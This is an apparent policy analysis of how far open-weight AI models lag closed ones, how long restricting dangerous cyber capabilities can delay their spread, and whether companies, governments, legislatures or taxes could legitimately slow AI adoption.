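| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
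| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days because 29 days passed. It will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Barry's estimate dates from a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so it describes an older open model.

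The estimates also measure the lag from different starting points. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, whereas Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Suppose a company limits a model to selected customers for two months, then sells it to everyone, and an open model matches it a month later. Raschka's method would give a lag of one month, while counting from the restricted release would give three months.

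The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions, or train on them by accident. AISI's short tasks test one skill at a time, while its long attacks also require a model to plan and keep going. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the persistence, and treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

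Lags also vary by subject because developers have different priorities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A developer may even hold back an ability. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, though the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

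Open models do not always trail further in cybersecurity, and CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. A lag of three to seven months is a reasonable range for planning, though results on private benchmarks suggest that the true lag is sometimes longer.

### How long one company's restriction can last

If no closed rival has an equal model, a restriction can hold back a capability until an open-weight model catches up:

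months of delay left = lag − months since the closed model's launch

If the lag is six months, a company that restricts a model two months after launching it can gain at most four months.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched to selected organisations on 7 April, is the best test so far. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. Less than four months earlier, Anthropic had predicted that many developers would have such models in 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 slightly behind, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview, but some of these scores come from only a few tests. By November people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro as well. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore kept its abilities out of open-weight models for roughly six or seven months.

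In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was still significantly below the newest closed models. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) was therefore premature in declaring in June that the argument over restricting Mythos was pointless.

Competing closed models were a more immediate limit on what Anthropic could hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, and it scored 162 on the same index. Anthropic therefore mostly held back a three-point lead, plus whatever OpenAI's safeguards stopped GPT-5.5's users from doing. Those safeguards matter because an attacker gains little by moving from one well-protected closed model to another. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw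 the copies.

Defenders may have less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### Why most customers stayed with closed models

Most customers stayed with closed models in 2025, though open models cost much less and may catch up within months. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's records from May to September and found that closed models had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. Closed models cost roughly six times as much on average, while open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

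Many customers paid more for a model with lower scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had far more use than the open model Qwen 235B, although it cost $2.00 per million input tokens and Qwen cost $0.18. Qwen scored 75% on a science test, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding test.

Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores, although the difference was not statistically significant in versions of the analysis that let it vary with the scores. They estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion market-wide in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both better and cheaper. That estimate is speculative because they extrapolated from a marketplace with about 1% of the market and assumed that only price and benchmark scores matter.

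Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, so he has some interest in finding that people underuse open models. But the basic pattern is hard to dispute, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try open models.

There are several possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about a large price rise.

Some customers may stay out of **habit**, having never compared models. A doubled bill would give them a reason to look, and many might leave at once because the savings from switching are already large. A price rise would therefore be expected to cause the sharpest loss of customers if habit is what keeps them.

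Switching AI models can mean rewriting prompts, testing results and retraining staff. Suppose a company pays $12,000 a month for a closed model and could pay $2,000 for an open one, but switching would cost $150,000. Over a year, the lower price would save it $120,000, which is less than the cost of switching, so it stays. If the closed model's price doubles for the whole year, the saving rises to $264,000 and the company should switch. If the price doubles for only two months, the saving is $144,000 and it should still stay. A lasting price rise is therefore more likely than a short one to move companies to open models.

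**Trust.** A hospital may refuse to use a Chinese model at any price. A price rise by its current supplier would do little to change that, but a new supplier might. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, so customers who object only to Chinese developers now have an American alternative, though it is about three months further behind than the Chinese models. If Ergo attracts many of these customers at current prices, distrust of Chinese developers was probably an important reason they hadn't switched earlier. Worries about sending data to China should already matter less than they seem to, because a customer can run an open model privately and send nothing to its developer.

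**Unmeasured quality.** Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss. When Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. Open models' longer lag on private benchmarks also suggests a quality gap that other benchmarks miss. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, adds that customers keep paying for the best closed models because they keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

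Unmeasured quality is the explanation with the best evidence, though it doesn't easily explain why customers used an older closed model such as GPT-4.1 for simple work. It predicts that a price rise would move routine tasks first and leave difficult ones where they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) already forecasts that open models will gain share in repetitive automation. If that is right, leakage would be highest in the work where policymakers trying to protect jobs would most want to slow automation.

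### What has changed since 2025

The share of AI use that goes to open models is uncertain even for 2025. Nagle and Yue put it at 15% to 30% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens between May and September, while Demirer and colleagues found 45% for August. The two teams must have counted differently. Both figures are more than a year old, and open models have since become stronger and, in some cases, more expensive.

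The price gap at the top of the market has become uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), this is the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, half the price of Opus 5.5, and a fifth of the list price of Fable 5.1, which scored slightly lower than Kimi on the index Willison cites. Sol customers who want to save money have little reason to choose Kimi at that price, though other hosts can now offer the model for less than Moonshot does. If OpenAI doubled Sol's price, Kimi would cost half as much as Sol.

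A shortage of computing capacity can slow a move to open models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights eases this problem because other companies can then serve the model from their own data centres.

### Unofficial resellers

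Resellers buy access where a provider allows it and sell it to people who can't get it directly or don't want to pay the official price. Reliable figures are scarce because resellers hide what they do.

Resale can also make a restriction look more effective than it is. Suppose a provider blocks a country that used 100 units a day, and resellers elsewhere then buy 30 units a day for customers in that country. The provider's records would show no use in the blocked country and 30 units of new daily demand elsewhere. That demand could come from half a dozen large accounts, with no record of the hundreds of small customers they serve.

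The incentive to resell access depends on which lever a provider uses. A general rise in token prices gives resellers no advantage, because they pay the higher price too. They gain more when a provider sells the same use at two prices. Anthropic reported that one subscriber on a $200 plan used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude, which shows how large that gap can be. A capability tier gives resellers something to sell that their customers can't buy officially at any price.

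A little resale would barely weaken a price rise meant to protect jobs, but it could defeat a tier that restricts access to dangerous capabilities, since one malicious customer might be enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day.

### Copying a model by training

A developer can also send many requests to a strong model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. If the developer then releases the new model's weights, people can use the copied abilities without paying the original company or obeying its limits. This is why Fable 5 had safeguards to detect attempts to copy it.

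The quality of the copies is disputed. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made this way without permission do not match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on some benchmarks. A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. The gap between public and private benchmarks gives the White House's claim some support. If a copy outperforms the original at something, its developer must have added some of that ability by other means.

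Neither side measured how much copying contributed. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the closed model's answers and one without.

Keeping a model from most customers may do little to lengthen the lag, judging by rough evidence from Mythos Preview. Only about 200 organisations had official access to it, so a competitor could hardly have collected its answers on a large scale. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it after about the usual lag for cybersecurity. Z.ai might have learned from other closed models, such as GPT-5.5, but it apparently didn't need wide access to Mythos Preview.

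### One company, all US companies, or everyone

The following scenario compares three groups that might double their prices. Every number is an assumption, though the starting shares resemble Nagle and Yue's.

- Customers use 1,000 units of AI a day: 300 from one US company, 500 from the other leading US companies, and 200 from hosts of open-weight models.
- If one US company doubles its prices, 50 of every 100 units stay, 30 move to closed rivals, 10 move to open models, and customers give up 10.
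- If all the leading US companies double their prices, the 30 units that would have gone to closed rivals divide differently. Customers keep 15 where they are, move 10 to open models and give up 5.
- If the hosts of open models double their prices too, half of the use that would have moved to open models stays and customers give up the other half. Existing users of open models give up the same share as everyone else, 25%.

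| Who doubles prices | Their use before and after | Moves to closed rivals | Moves to open models | Given up | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US company | 300 → 150 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 80% |
| All leading US companies | 800 → 520 | None | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| US companies and hosts of open models | 1,000 → 750 | None | None | 250 | None |

Total use falls by 3%, 12% and 25%. The companies also reduce use more by acting together than they could by acting separately. If each lost 10 of every 100 units from the market, as the single company does, the total would fall by 80 units instead of 120. The difference comes from customers who would have switched to a closed rival if it had not become expensive too.

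The result for US companies acting together depends heavily on why customers have stayed with closed models. Suppose habit is the main reason and the price rise breaks it, so that 50 of every 100 units move to open models, 40 stay and customers give up 10. Total use then falls by only 8%, and open models end up with about two thirds of the market. The US companies' revenue falls by 20%, instead of rising by 30% as in the original version. A joint price rise that looks profitable at first could therefore lose the companies a lot of revenue if customers turned out to be less loyal than in 2025. Competition law might also not allow such an agreement.

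ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that American restrictions on access have already moved the frontier to Chinese developers instead of reducing attacks. The 2026 restrictions can't have started this shift, since Chinese companies already made most of the strongest open models in Nagle and Yue's 2025 data. But a joint price rise could strengthen those companies. In the scenario, use of open models grows by 80% even if most customers don't switch, and some of the added revenue would pay for training the next model. ORF also points out that defenders without access to the restricted American models may have to rely on open ones, so some leakage helps the people a restriction excludes.

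The last row of the table is the hardest to achieve. Developers of open models can't raise the price of weights that people have already downloaded, and any host that stayed out of the agreement could undercut the rest. Developers can, however, delay or withhold new weights. Z.ai postponed the open release of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay was evidently short, because people were testing the open model by September.

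A company that restricts access to a new and dangerous capability on its own may gain only weeks before a closed rival catches up. If all the leading US closed-model companies restricted it together, they might gain four to seven months, which is how far open models trail in cybersecurity. If Chinese developers also stopped releasing weights but Amazon did not, Ergo's position on general benchmarks suggests that the delay would grow by only about three months.

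## Who could legitimately hold the levers

A decision that covers more companies can slow adoption more, but it also does more harm if it is biased or careless. Four tests help in judging who should make such decisions:

- Legal authority: the law allows the decision-maker to do this.
- Checkable reasons: the decision-maker gives reasons that outsiders can compare with evidence.
- Equal treatment: users in similar positions get the same prices, limits and access.
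- Appeal: somebody else can overturn the decision soon enough to make a difference.

A decision can pass all four tests and still be bad. A legislature could debate a tax openly for a year, apply it to everyone and still set it far too high. Passing the tests also takes time. An official who has to publish reasons and hear objections can rarely act within hours, which is a problem if a dangerous model is already on sale.

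### One company acting alone

A US company can generally choose its own prices and customers, as long as it decides independently. Anthropic therefore didn't need permission to keep Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI wouldn't need it to double its token prices. European law is stricter with dominant companies, which may not charge unfair prices or disadvantage some customers by treating equivalent ones differently.

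A single company does much worse on the other three tests. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University proposal (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), describes what happened to Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent used Claude by default. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was giving priority to lasting partnerships because capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

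Outsiders could not tell how much Anthropic's decision was due to limited capacity and how much to rivalry. Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. Windsurf could complain in public but had no obvious place to appeal, and some of its users left. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf.

A company answers mainly to its owners and customers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a translator who loses work to Claude cannot. In a private company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation above $900 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth more than $18 billion. In a listed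 company, $2 million in shares is enough.

Customers can leave if a company raises its prices, which limits how much it can charge. Customers have less influence over a restricted release, because the people it excludes are not yet paying for the model.

A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from everyone else, as OpenAI's employees did with GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its launch. If a company kept a new coding model to itself for six months, its engineers could use it to improve products that compete with those of its customers. The company would be slowing adoption by others while speeding up its own. It could remove this advantage by applying the same restriction to its own staff, except those who test the model's safety.

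### Companies acting together

An agreement between competitors would slow adoption more than separate decisions would, but it would probably break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, so companies cannot defend it by showing that the prices were reasonable. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

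Agreeing to limit output carries much the same risk, because scarcity raises prices. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly halved every subscriber's weekly allowance, customers would get half as much for the same fee. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that these three companies received 88% of business spending on AI models through APIs in 2025. Google also owns part of Anthropic, its competitor. A court would probably not regard an agreement among the three as harmless.

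Good intentions are a weak defence for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule by the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to raise prices to protect society would be making much the same argument.

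Informal approval from officials, even from the White House, would not protect AI companies either. In a 1940 case, oil companies said that the federal government had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for approving such schemes and the companies had not followed it.

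Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that fix prices or limit production, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Irish beef processors had planned to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter because it had too many factories. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice found that the plan's purpose was to restrict competition, even though the processors wanted to rescue their industry.

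Article 101 allows exceptions. To qualify, an agreement must improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let companies that made over 90% of the washing machines sold in Europe agree to stop making the least efficient ones, partly because of the environmental benefits.

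An agreement to withhold a hacking capability until software maintainers have fixed the most serious flaws looks somewhat like the washing machine case. It restricts one harmful feature, and companies could still compete on everything else. An agreement to double token prices looks more like the beef case. The companies would also struggle to show that it was necessary, since a tax could reduce use just as much without giving them the money.

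Companies can still lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, because US courts protect joint lobbying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to regulate the pace of AI development. Publicly supporting each other's proposals in this way is very different from a private agreement on price.

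Congress could also create an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement that the Attorney General has found necessary. The government used such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement to delay releasing a hacking model might qualify because the act covers threats to national defence, but an agreement to slow the automation of call centres almost certainly would not.

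Farming offers a precedent for limiting sales. Under a 1937 law, the Agriculture Department can restrict how much of certain crops growers sell, after a public hearing and usually a vote by the growers. The restrictions can outlast the conditions that justified them. The department created a raisin reserve in 1949, and more than fifty years later growers had to set aside 47% of their crop in one season. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take the raisins without paying for them.

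An exemption would provide legal authority, but someone outside the industry would still have to check the reasons and hear complaints. A joint price rise could increase the companies' combined revenue, which would give them a reason to keep prices high after the original danger had passed.

### A government acting case by case

The US government intervened in at least three releases in 2026. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and opposed a wider release of Mythos Preview.

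The order had the clearest legal authority because it cited a statute, although it is unsettled whether a chatbot's reply to a foreign user is an export. The request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best model may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI began its limited preview two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and Wingrove and Metz describe the company as acting under pressure.

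The government's reasons were hard to check. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the order, his letter referred to "significant progress" in addressing risks. According to Wingrove and Metz, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The letter would not have shown another company how to avoid a similar order. Anthropic argued that no provider can make a model's safeguards impossible to get around, so the government must accept some risk, but outsiders did not know how much.

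It is also hard to tell whether the government treated companies equally. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. The dispute may have been unrelated to the Commerce Department's order, but without published criteria, neither the department nor Anthropic could easily have shown whether the two were connected.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. A small developer might be unable to arrange such a meeting, and a company's access to its own product should not depend on how well its executives get on with the government.

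Courts would have been a difficult alternative. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the law courts usually use to review federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The Commerce Department hears some appeals itself, which is a weaker safeguard than review by an independent judge.

Governments can also influence access as customers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates the contract. Its terms can effectively become the policy of the whole administration, and other agencies then look for exceptions. The dispute over Mythos Preview also shows a conflict of interest, because the government was helping to decide who else could use a model that it wanted to use itself.

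However, case-by-case action is fast. The June order took effect within hours, faster than any legislature or ordinary regulator could have acted. A law could keep that speed and require a quick review afterwards. US federal courts have a similar rule. When a judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify the June order to a judge by 26 June, the day it first relaxed the order.

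### A regulator with powers set by law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
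| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control over releases | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model's release | Government safety standards and power to block releases |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Power over prices or volume of use | None described | None described | None described |

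The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating pace, because it would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. The government could, for example, limit the computing power a company uses to train its next model. The company could still sell as much access to its current model as it liked, at any price.

The bills would affect adoption by giving a regulator control over releases. A regulator that can refuse a release can also bargain over it, for example by approving a model on condition that hospitals and water companies get it a month before everyone else. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would give that approach clearer legal authority, but outsiders could check the decisions only if the regulator published its criteria and its reasons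 for each refusal.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to controlling how much people use AI. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown after consulting two other senior officials, and throttling could work like a compulsory rate limit. But the power covers only systems that can cause catastrophic harm, so a government could not use it to give accountants more time to retrain.

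The SAFE AI Act, as outlined in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would provide for due process and civil penalties, and would limit emergency orders to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. This would partly deal with companies that withhold a dangerous model from customers but use it themselves, though a model that passed the tests could still give its developer a private advantage.

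A law can also treat companies more equally than voluntary commitments do. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only legislation can require them everywhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups went further in a letter to the Senate, asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add their own rules. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet their demand for binding government standards.

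States could become important because many already regulate schools, hospitals and professions. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. According to FAI, a think tank, it would generally have left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. A state could therefore prohibit schools from using AI to mark exams until a set date, for example. This is close to the sector-specific restrictions that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

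The bills would work slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Large developers typically retire a model version sooner than that, so many of the models on sale when Congress passed the act would be gone before most of it applied. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will then control both houses.

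### Amodei's proposal and regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a US law in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. Under the speed limits, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

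This would pace development. Anthropic could obey every part of it while halving the price of Claude and doubling its usage caps.

It might still slow adoption indirectly, because new versions account for almost all of the fall in quality-adjusted prices that Zhang and colleagues measured. If slower development halved the rate of that fall, the price of a given capability would drop by about 46% a year instead of 71%. The effect could be smaller if companies used the extra time to make existing models cheaper to run.

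Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the presidential adviser also involved in the dispute over Mythos, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

Capture can produce rules that are too strict for competitors or too weak for the company that wrote them. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue but 20% for one with $100 million, so the larger company might welcome the rule. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid this by making its requirements depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for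 advanced AI* (2026).

Critics have also accused Anthropic of the opposite fault. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down. Amodei replies in general terms that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it has already begun working with outside evaluators. Both accounts could be true. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, sensibly concludes that the government should regulate AI and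 not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Outsiders can estimate who would gain and who would lose from a rule, even though they cannot measure Amodei's motives. By that standard, a legal minimum price for tokens would deserve more suspicion than Amodei's speed limit, because it could let Anthropic earn more while doing less, whereas the speed limit would make the company wait.

### Equal access and the risk of misuse

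Ramzanali and Rajan want a law to stop AI companies from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. They compare it to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and to much older rules for railways, telephones and inns. English courts were already imposing a similar duty on innkeepers in the fourteenth century.

Their model law covers prices, discounts, rate limits, speed and access to particular versions of a model. A company could not favour its own products or those of its investors, and it would have to publish its prices and policies for refusing service. The law would allow tiers at different prices if they were open to everyone on reasonable terms.

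Companies could still use most general levers. OpenAI could double its token prices, tighten the caps for all Plus subscribers or charge more for Astra than for Luna. Anthropic would find it harder to justify letting subscribers use its own Claude Code at a flat fee while charging by the token for OpenClaw, a third-party tool. It could argue that the tools place different demands on its servers, but it would need evidence.

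The rule would also raise awkward questions about Project Glasswing. Wingrove and Metz list Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with access to Mythos, and all three have invested in Anthropic. They also maintain software that billions of people depend on, which is a good security reason to include them. Under the model law, Anthropic would have to show that a similar company could get access on the same terms without having invested.

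The main objection to equal access is that it could help criminals. A provider often cannot tell an honest security researcher from an attacker, so it may have to refuse many honest people to keep out a few dangerous ones. Ramzanali and Rajan include exceptions for illegal activity, security incidents and companies that foreign adversaries control, but it is unclear how broadly these would apply. If they let a provider refuse only customers it had reason to suspect, a programme like Glasswing could be illegal. A broader reading would let a provider cut off a company like Windsurf and justify it on security grounds.

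Published criteria could reduce the problem. A provider might require two-factor authentication, a named security officer and a record of fixing reported flaws, and admit any organisation that met these conditions. Two hospitals would not be similar customers for this purpose if only one of them met the conditions. An independent body could hear appeals in private, so the provider would not have to reveal weaknesses in its safeguards. Published criteria would not help if the provider had room for only 200 organisations and 2,000 qualified.

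The case for a neutrality law also depends on how much power each provider has. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months. But Windsurf now offers more than 20 models, and by October 2026 three companies had models of nearly equal strength. A customer who loses one provider therefore often has reasonable alternatives. Equal access matters most when one company has a capability that no other can match, which is also when the misuse objection is strongest.

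### A tax set by a legislature

A token tax would have the firmest legal basis of any way to raise AI prices across the market. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and legislators would have to defend the rate in public. Companies could contest their bills in court, and voters could remove the legislators who set the tax. In the EU, a common token tax would generally need the agreement of all 27 member states, so national taxes might be more realistic.

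The tax would treat users equally in that everyone would pay the same rate per token, though speakers of some languages would pay more for the same work. Foreign customers of American companies might pay it too, though they have no vote. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax goods exported from a state. It is uncertain whether that covers a chatbot's reply, but foreign customers could point out that in June the government treated their use of Fable 5 as an export.

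A legislature would struggle to keep a flat per-token tax at the right rate, because the tax becomes a larger share of the total price as AI gets cheaper. Congress could reduce this problem by writing a formula for the rate into the law or requiring a new vote every year. Either would be slower than a company changing its prices, but would give customers more warning.

### Rationing by wealth

Any price rise, whether a company or a legislature imposes it, restricts poorer people more. If a $20 monthly subscription doubles, a subscriber pays an extra $240 a year, which is 1.2% of an income of $20,000 but 0.12% of an income of $200,000. A student might cancel, while a consultant who uses the service for trivial tasks might not notice the increase. Charging everyone the same price treats them equally in a narrow sense, but the burden is very unequal.

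In 1977 Weitzman compared selling a scarce good with giving everyone the same ration, to see which was better at getting it to the people who needed it most. He found that prices worked better when needs varied widely and rations worked better when incomes were very unequal. Both conditions apply to AI. A programmer may need thousands of times as many tokens as someone who asks for an occasional recipe, which favours prices, but incomes differ enormously between countries, which favours rations.

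Quotas could give each person a fixed allowance at a low price. People who needed more could buy unused allowances from others, so the money would go to light users instead of the provider. The system would need a reliable way to prevent people from opening several accounts. It would also work badly for companies, since giving a bakery and a hospital the same quota would make little sense. A quota per employee would reward companies for keeping staff on the payroll but do little to stop them automating the work.

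Lotteries suit places that a provider cannot divide, such as early access to a model it can serve to only a few organisations. In 2008 the US state of Oregon drew names from a waiting list of about 90,000 people for limited places in its public health insurance programme. Economists then compared winners with losers to measure the insurance's effects. A lottery for early access to an AI model would produce this kind of evidence, which most releases in 2026 lack, because chance alone would decide who got the model first. It would be a poor way to choose defenders of critical software, but it could decide between equally qualified applicants.

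Public-interest access would reserve free or cheap use for particular groups. The volunteers who maintain open-source software have a strong claim, since they protect millions of users and may be unable to afford a model like Astra. It is harder to decide who else qualifies. A hospital, a newspaper and a church could all claim to serve the public. If a company chose between them privately, the choice would raise the same doubts about reasons and appeals as its other decisions.

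A legislature could instead return the revenue from a token tax in equal payments. Suppose that, after any reduction in use, 10 people in a group of 100 use 50 million tokens a year each and the other 90 use 1 million each. A tax of $10 per million tokens then raises $5,900, enough to pay everyone $59. A light user pays $10 in tax and comes out $49 ahead, while a heavy user pays $500 and loses $441 after the payment. Each extra token still costs more because the payment does not depend on how much a person uses.

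Households would gain less from the rebate if companies passed their token taxes on to customers through higher prices for insurance, software or legal advice. Poorer households would then pay some of the tax without using AI directly, though an equal payment could still leave many of them better off. The rebate would not help a student in Kenya who paid a higher price for an American model, unless the United States shared the money with people abroad.
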